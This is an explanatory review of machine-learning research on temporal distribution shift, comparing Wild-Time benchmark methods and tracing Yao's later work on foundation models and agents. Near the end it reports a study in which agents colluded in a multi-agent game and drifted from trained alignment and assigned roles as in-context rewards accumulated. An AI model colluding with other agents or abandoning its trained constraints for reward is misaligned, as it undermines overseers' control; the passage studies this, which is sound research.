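Label shift probably contributes in other datasets too. Teney and colleagues showed that the classes become more evenly balanced over time in Yearbook and arXiv as well as in MIMIC-Readmission, and Yao and colleagues' plots show class proportions changing in every dataset. On arXiv, Teney and colleagues compared many training methods and found that accuracy on later titles was higher when the class proportions in training were closer to the later ones. They also tried resampling the training titles to match the later proportions exactly, which no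 one could do in practice. The result followed the same trend, so they suspected that most of these methods helped by correcting label shift.

But label shift can't explain all of Wild-Time's drops. On Yearbook, the two classes are nearly balanced in the training years and ERM gets 98% of portraits right, so it must be accurate on both. Changing only the proportions of the classes could lower its accuracy by a few points at most, but it fell by 18.5. The 18-point drop in AUC on MIMIC-Mortality must also have another cause, because AUC compares patients who died with patients who survived and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

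### Thirteen methods compared

Yao and colleagues compared ERM with 12 other methods. Of the methods not yet introduced, four come from *continual learning*, which trains a model on a sequence of datasets. Fine-tuning continues training on each new period. EWC and SI do the same but discourage changes to parameters that mattered for earlier periods. A-GEM stores old examples and aims to keep the model from getting worse on them. SWA averages the model's parameters over the course of training. The team ran SimCLR and SwaV, which first learn image features without labels, only on the two image datasets, and both methods did worse than ERM on each.

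The table shows average performance on the later years, over three training runs.

| Method | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | Readmission | Mortality | HuffPost | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.5 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 50.3 |
| EWC | 80.1 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 |
| SI | 78.7 | 44.3 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 70.5 | 50.2 |
| A-GEM | 81.0 | 44.1 | 64.0 | 61.8 | 70.2 | 50.3 |
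| GroupDRO-T | 77.1 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 76.9 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| CORAL-T | 77.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 42.3 |
| IRM-T | 80.5 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 35.8 |
| Vanilla mixup | 76.7 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 45.1 |
| LISA | 83.7 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| SWA | 84.3 | 54.1 | 59.9 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 44.4 |

No method beat ERM on more than three of the six tasks. If anything, the setup put ERM at a disadvantage, because the researchers picked the dates on which its gap was largest.

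LISA beat ERM on Yearbook, MIMIC-Mortality and arXiv and lost on the other three tasks. Its leads on Yearbook (4.2 points) and MIMIC-Mortality (3.5 points) are smaller than the standard deviations between ERM runs, which were 6.2 and 9.0 points. The 1.9-point lead on arXiv is clearer, because the standard deviations there were 1.0 for ERM and 0.5 for LISA. Resampling can't explain that lead, because LISA chose its pairs by class alone. LISA trailed ERM by 1.7 points on FMoW-Time, and that difference is just as clear.

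The largest dependable gain came from continual learning on arXiv. Fine-tuning reached 50.3% on later titles, 4.4 points above ERM, and EWC reached 50.4%. Fine-tuning scored lower than ERM on the training years (51.4% against 53.8%), but its score fell only about a point on later titles. This is probably because it trains on the most recent titles last, while ERM weights titles from 2007 and 2016 equally. The advantage was between 3.5 and 4.5 points across three different language models.

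On FMoW-Time, fine-tuning scored 9.9 points below ERM on the later years and 10.4 below on the training years, so the fine-tuned model had learned the task less well to begin with. Yao and colleagues noted that most continual-learning methods are designed to stop a model from forgetting old tasks, which is a different goal from preparing it for new data.

EWC's win on MIMIC-Readmission is probably only apparent. It scored 77.8% on the training years and 66.4% on the later ones, almost exactly what a model would get by always predicting the more common class. None of the 13 methods beat that rule on the later data.

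Yao and colleagues reported that most Eval-Stream results agreed with these results. They also repeated the Eval-Fix comparison with 30% of the data for training instead of 90%, and concluded that ERM remained ahead. That holds on some tasks, but the HuffPost result is hard to trust. Every method's accuracy fell to between 11% and 16% on later headlines and was about as low on headlines from the training years. With 11 categories, that is close to guessing, so the training had probably failed.

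Wild-Time suggests that future methods should allow for an invariant rule that may hold only for a while. A model would then need to detect when to update its rule, and to adapt using recent labeled data and current unlabeled data.

### Is the model out of date, or is the new data harder?

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argued that the usual gap between training years and later years mixes up two things. A model may have failed to keep up, or the later examples may be harder for any model. They proposed dividing the accuracy of an old model by that of a model trained up to the target year:

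$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}$$

Here $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy in year $\tau$ of a model trained on data up to year $t$. If an old model scores 40% in a year when an up-to-date one scores 50%, the ratio is 0.8. If both score 40%, the ratio is 1, and the old model's age does not explain its low accuracy.

From this ratio they calculated how long a model stays usable. On FMoW-Time, a fine-tuned model kept at least 60% of the up-to-date model's accuracy for 5.1 years on average. That threshold is lenient, since a model with 30% accuracy would pass in a year when an up-to-date one scored 50%. But the test covered only the next six years, and the results for four of the ten starting years reached that limit, so the true average may be longer.

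Iovine and colleagues plotted the features of Yearbook's portraits by decade and found that the male and female clusters, well separated in 1955–1964, increasingly overlapped later. They took this as a sign that the task gets harder. In the check by Yao and colleagues, a model trained on all years scored 94.6% on the later portraits, only 3.4 points below ERM's accuracy on the training years, which suggests that any increase in difficulty is small. Unless overlap between training and test data greatly inflated that score, most of Yearbook's drop occurs because the models weren't trained on the newer styles.

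### Attempts to do better

A more ambitious idea is to predict what a future model would look like. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, fine-tuned a model on one period after another and saved its parameters $\theta_t$ each time. They then tried to construct a better model for the future from these saved versions, without using any future data. One approach averaged them, and another shrank the latest parameters toward zero. A third continued in the direction of the latest change:

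$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta_t + \alpha\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

The researchers set the step size $\alpha$ to the value that would have worked best one period earlier. They tested these methods, along with ERM, GroupDRO, IRM, CORAL, EWC and A-GEM, on Yearbook, FMoW-Time, HuffPost, arXiv and two news-text tasks.

No method was consistently better than using the latest model, and extrapolation was consistently worse. When Madaan and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for news summaries using future data, the best value was often below one and sometimes negative, which means the model should have moved backward. Shrinking the parameters helped on the news tasks but did poorly on the Wild-Time datasets. The researchers argued that without some assumption about how the data change, the future can differ from the past in any way, so no algorithm can guarantee good results.

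Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, did make such an assumption. In their model, the data change through many small random disturbances, and periods close in time tend to resemble each other. Recent data are then the most relevant, but there may be too few of them to learn from alone. Their method, RIDER, balances the two by minimizing a weighted loss,

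$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k \,\hat{R}_{T+1-k}(\theta)$$

where $\hat{R}_{T+1-k}$ is the average loss on the data from $k$ periods before the target. The weights $\beta_k$ combine an equal share for every period, a bonus for the latest one, and a part that fades exponentially with age. Cross-validation sets the balance among them.

Jeong and colleagues took networks that Yao and colleagues had trained on Yearbook and used RIDER to train a new final layer for each. Accuracy on the later portraits rose for 10 of the 11 methods and fell for GroupDRO, from 76.4% to 76.2%. The average gain across all 11, which did not include LISA, was 2.8 points. ERM rose from 80.9% to 84.0%, and the standard deviation between its runs fell from 3.5 to 0.8 points. A-GEM reached the highest accuracy, 84.9%.

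This is the most promising result so far, but it covers only one of Wild-Time's six tasks. Saved networks for arXiv and HuffPost were not public, those for the hospital records didn't fit the available data, and FMoW-Time needed too much computing power. The gain is also measured against the original networks, so some of it may come from retraining the last layer rather than from weighting the years. RIDER is itself a form of ERM that counts some years more than others. No method in these studies has reliably beaten ERM across the Wild-Time tasks, and the clearest gains, on arXiv and Yearbook, came from training that favors recent data.

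## How did this work feed Yao's later research on reliable AI?

The 2022 papers directly influenced one of Yao's next methods for distribution shift, which competes with LISA and rejects its central aim. Their influence on Yao's later research on foundation models and agents is harder to document. That research addresses similar problems, often with the same coauthors, but its main papers don't build on LISA, C-Mixup or Wild-Time.

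### A separate model for each domain

The closest successor is D3G, a method for domain shift from *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2023). LISA is designed to learn one rule that holds in every domain. D3G was designed without that goal, because a feature that is misleading in general can still be useful within a particular domain.

D3G trains a network with a separate final part, or head, for each training domain. For an example $x$ from a new domain $t$, it averages the heads' predictions and gives more weight to related domains:

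$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_d a_{dt}\, f^{(d)}(x)}{\sum_d a_{dt}}$$

Here $f^{(d)}$ is the head for training domain $d$, and $a_{dt}$ is the strength of the relation between $d$ and $t$. Suppose the heads for two states predict temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees, and the two states' relations to a new state have strengths 0.8 and 0.2. The prediction for the new state is then 12 degrees.

The relations come from facts about the domains, such as the locations of countries, and training then refines them. For example, Turkey is close to Syria and Saudi Arabia, but its buildings look more European, so training weakens its links to both.

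Yao and colleagues compared D3G with more than 20 other methods, including LISA. The temperature results are squared errors, so lower is better. The satellite results are accuracy in the worst domain and the drug-binding results are AUC, both in percent.

| Test | ERM | LISA | Best rival | D3G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, northern to southern states | 0.445 | 0.467 | 0.371 | 0.342 |
| Temperature, eastern to western states | 0.328 | 0.345 | 0.262 | 0.236 |
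| Satellite images, new Asian countries | 26.1 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 28.1 |
| Satellite images, FMoW | 34.9 | 34.6 | 37.6 | 39.5 |
| Drug binding to new proteins, first dataset | 74.1 | 74.3 | 75.4 | 78.7 |
| Drug binding to new proteins, second dataset | 71.9 | 71.5 | 73.6 | 77.2 |

D3G came first on all six tests. Yao and colleagues reported an average improvement of 10.6% over the best earlier method, but the six rows above average only about 6%, so the larger figure probably includes a synthetic task. The relations explain only part of the gain. When the researchers averaged all heads equally, they still got a little under half of D3G's improvement over ERM, with scores of 26.9% on the Asian images and 76.2% on the first drug dataset.

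LISA did no better than ERM in these tests, even though LISA's inventors ran them. The LISA paper had reported a 3.2-point lead on FMoW. Here, every baseline also received information about the domains as input, and ERM scored slightly higher.

Unlike LISA, D3G needs the domain of each test example and information about how that domain relates to the training domains. In the synthetic task, it did poorly on test domains with no similar training domain. Yao and colleagues proved that weighting by relations beats equal weighting in the worst case, but the proof assumes that domains with similar descriptions follow similar rules.

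Like the 2022 work, D3G addresses distribution shift and uses the FMoW data, but it does not mix training examples. It uses LISA as a baseline and cites both LISA and C-Mixup as methods that seek an invariant predictor.

### Adapting only some layers

*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022), with Yao among its seven authors, took another approach. It appeared in October 2022, so it is more a parallel project than a successor. Unlike LISA, which gets no data from the new distribution, surgical fine-tuning assumes a small labeled sample from it. It continues training on that sample but updates only some of the network's layers, which protects what the others have already learned.

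The best layers to update depend on the shift. Hospitals in Camelyon17 differ partly in lighting, which affects the raw input. Updating only the first layer raised accuracy there from 86.2% to 95.6%, while updating the whole network gave 92.3%. In FMoW, regions differ more in the shape and spacing of buildings, which later layers represent. Updating the last three layers raised accuracy from 35.5% to 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for the whole network.

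Choosing the wrong layers can hurt performance, since updating the last three layers on Camelyon17 gave only 87.5%. Lee and colleagues also tested rules for choosing the layers automatically. These could beat updating the whole network, but they did not beat the best manual choice.

Surgical fine-tuning shares four datasets with LISA: Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17 and FMoW. This is weak evidence of influence, because all four are standard benchmarks that other groups introduced. Surgical fine-tuning uses no mixing, and Lee and colleagues motivate it with earlier research on fine-tuning.

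### Distribution shift in foundation models

Yao then moved to the University of North Carolina as a professor. The UNC School of Data Science and Society described Yao's research as "building reliable and responsible large-scale AI models", also known as foundation models. Developers train these models on broad data and adapt them to many tasks.

A survey with almost the same wording in its title followed: *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025), with Yao as last author. Distribution shift is one of its nine topics, alongside others such as privacy, bias and hallucination. Yang and colleagues use the standard definition and distinguish three kinds:

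- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, but the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same.
- **Label shift:** the frequencies of the labels, $p(y)$, change, but the inputs typical of each label stay the same.
- **Concept shift:** the relation $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes.

The survey's opening example is a model trained before 2023 that still places the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami. This looks like concept shift, because the same question now has a different correct answer. Blending old examples can't supply that answer, so the model needs new information.

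The remedies fall into three groups. A system can detect unfamiliar inputs and flag them for review. Developers can try to make the model more robust in advance through data augmentation, adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors), label smoothing (training toward less certain labels), invariant learning or combining several models. They can also adapt the model to the new conditions by putting examples or retrieved documents in the prompt, fine-tuning it, training it at test time or editing specific facts in it.

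According to the survey, several of the older remedies worked poorly in tests by Yuan and colleagues (2023). Simple text augmentation often made language models worse, label smoothing did not help them generalize, and combining models brought little improvement.

The section on distribution shift in Yang and colleagues' survey describes ordinary mixup but doesn't discuss LISA, C-Mixup or Wild-Time. The bibliography includes the first two but not Wild-Time. Yang and colleagues do call for models that keep learning as the world changes without forgetting what they learned earlier, which is close to Wild-Time's recommendation, but they cite other work for this.

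### Spurious correlations in image descriptions

Spurious correlation reappears in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023). When vision-language models describe images, they sometimes mention objects that are not there. If grass and sky often appear together in the training data, a model may mention both when the picture shows only grass, which resembles the Waterbirds problem.

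Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly two objects $a$ and $b$ go together as

$$\frac{|S(a) \cap S(b)|}{|S(a)| + |S(b)|}$$

where $S(a)$ is the set of descriptions that mention $a$. If 100 descriptions mention grass, 100 mention sky and 60 mention both, the value is $60/200 = 0.3$. The score of a description adds up these values for every hallucinated object paired with each other object in the description.

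The researchers found higher scores in descriptions with hallucinations. However, this formula automatically gives a description without hallucinations a score of zero, so the comparison is informative only if they scored accurate descriptions another way. They also found that hallucinations were more common among objects the model generated with high uncertainty and objects mentioned near the end of a description.

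Their remedy, LURE, is a second model that corrects the descriptions:

1. GPT-3.5 adds plausible but absent objects to correct descriptions.
2. A placeholder replaces objects that are uncertain or come late in the text.
3. The second model learns to recover the correct description from the altered one and the image.
4. In use, LURE puts placeholders into a new description in the same way, and the second model rewrites it.

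Zhou and colleagues tested LURE on six open-source models. It outperformed the best earlier method on a standard hallucination measure, in ratings by a GPT model and in human evaluation.

LURE shares three authors with LISA (Yao, Linjun Zhang and Chelsea Finn), and both methods alter training examples to weaken a spurious correlation. But Zhou and colleagues don't describe LURE as building on LISA, and they credit other researchers for its main components. Their score draws on work by Biten and colleagues (2022), and the correcting model draws on denoising autoencoders, networks that learn to restore damaged inputs.

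### Agents that change after deployment

Yao's stated aims have since moved toward agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools. In a copy of the homepage saved in April 2026, Yao describes the research as "building generalizable and adaptive agentic foundation models". The first current direction listed is to keep agents adapting "in unseen environments and tasks". The statement of aims no longer includes the word "reliable", but the interest in unfamiliar conditions remains. Neither this statement nor the earlier university profile mentions the 2022 papers.

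Adaptation can cause problems. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents abandon trained behavior when they are rewarded for other behavior. The model's parameters stay fixed in these tests, but the researchers add each decision and its reward to the prompt, which influences the next decision.

In the first experiment, an agent solves easy math problems and then hard ones. On each problem, it can use a coding tool and lose 0.7 units, or reason alone and lose 0.2. A correct answer earns 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Using the tool is therefore worthwhile on a hard problem if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points, but on an easy problem the increase must be more than about 42 points.

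Han and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini and three versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained two of them to use the tool, one with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The table shows results on hard problems, in percent.

| Model | Tool use at start | Tool use in round 5 | Accuracy at start | Accuracy in round 5 |
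|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 | 47.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 | 28.7 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 | 17.2 | 59.2 | 45.2 |

Tool use fell sharply in all three Qwen models, and the two trained versions lost the most accuracy. Han and colleagues noted that both ended less accurate than the original model, but the evidence for this is weak for the DPO version. The percentages fit a test set of 157 problems, so the difference would be just two problems. The original model lost only 4.5 points of accuracy while its tool use nearly halved, so using the tool less often was not always harmful.

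In a second experiment, eight agents chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents that refused kept what they had. Training the agents not to collude reduced collusion at first. With a threshold of four colluders, the collusion rate was 76.8% for the original model, 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. When the threshold was low, early successes then eroded the trained behavior by drawing in more agents. In one run with GRPO, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to all eight. When the threshold was high, early failures strengthened the trained behavior by discouraging collusion, often until it nearly disappeared.

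In a third experiment, agents bargained over a number, with some told to raise it and others to lower it. The original Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly violated their assigned roles over six rounds, but the DPO-trained version of Qwen kept violations low throughout. It was trained on the same kind of bargaining scenarios used in the test, which may explain why it did better here than in the other experiments.

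In *MetaClaw*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat learning from experience as a remedy instead of a risk. When their agent fails at a task, a language model writes a short instruction for avoiding the mistake, such as making a backup before editing a file. The agent can use this instruction immediately. While the user is away, the system also updates the model's parameters with reinforcement learning. It discards results from before the latest instructions, because they no longer reflect how the agent behaves.

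On 30 simulated workdays, the instructions alone raised the accuracy of the model Kimi-K2.5 from 21.4% to 28.3%, and adding the parameter updates raised it to 40.6%. Accuracy still fell in every condition as the tasks became harder, and the adapted agents had little advantage in the last week. Xia and colleagues caution that the size of the gains may not carry over to real use. They measured only task performance, so the results don't show whether the agent kept to its other constraints as it learned.

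In both studies, as in Wild-Time, past experience can be a poor guide to later tasks. An agent that has seen only easy problems may learn that it doesn't need the tool, much as a model trained on old portraits learns outdated hairstyles. But in Wild-Time's main test, the model stays fixed while the data change. In the math experiment, the agent's behavior changes, partly because of its own earlier choices, while the hard problems stay the same. In MetaClaw, both the tasks and the agent change, and the agent receives feedback that Wild-Time's fixed models don't get.

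Neither paper cites LISA, C-Mixup or Wild-Time. MetaClaw does cite two of Yao's earlier papers, from 2020 and 2021, on meta-learning, which trains models to adapt quickly to new tasks. It also cites EWC, SI and A-GEM, three of the continual-learning methods that Wild-Time tested. Missing citations don't rule out influence, however. MetaClaw doesn't cite *Alignment Tipping Process* either, although the two papers share five authors and appeared five months apart.
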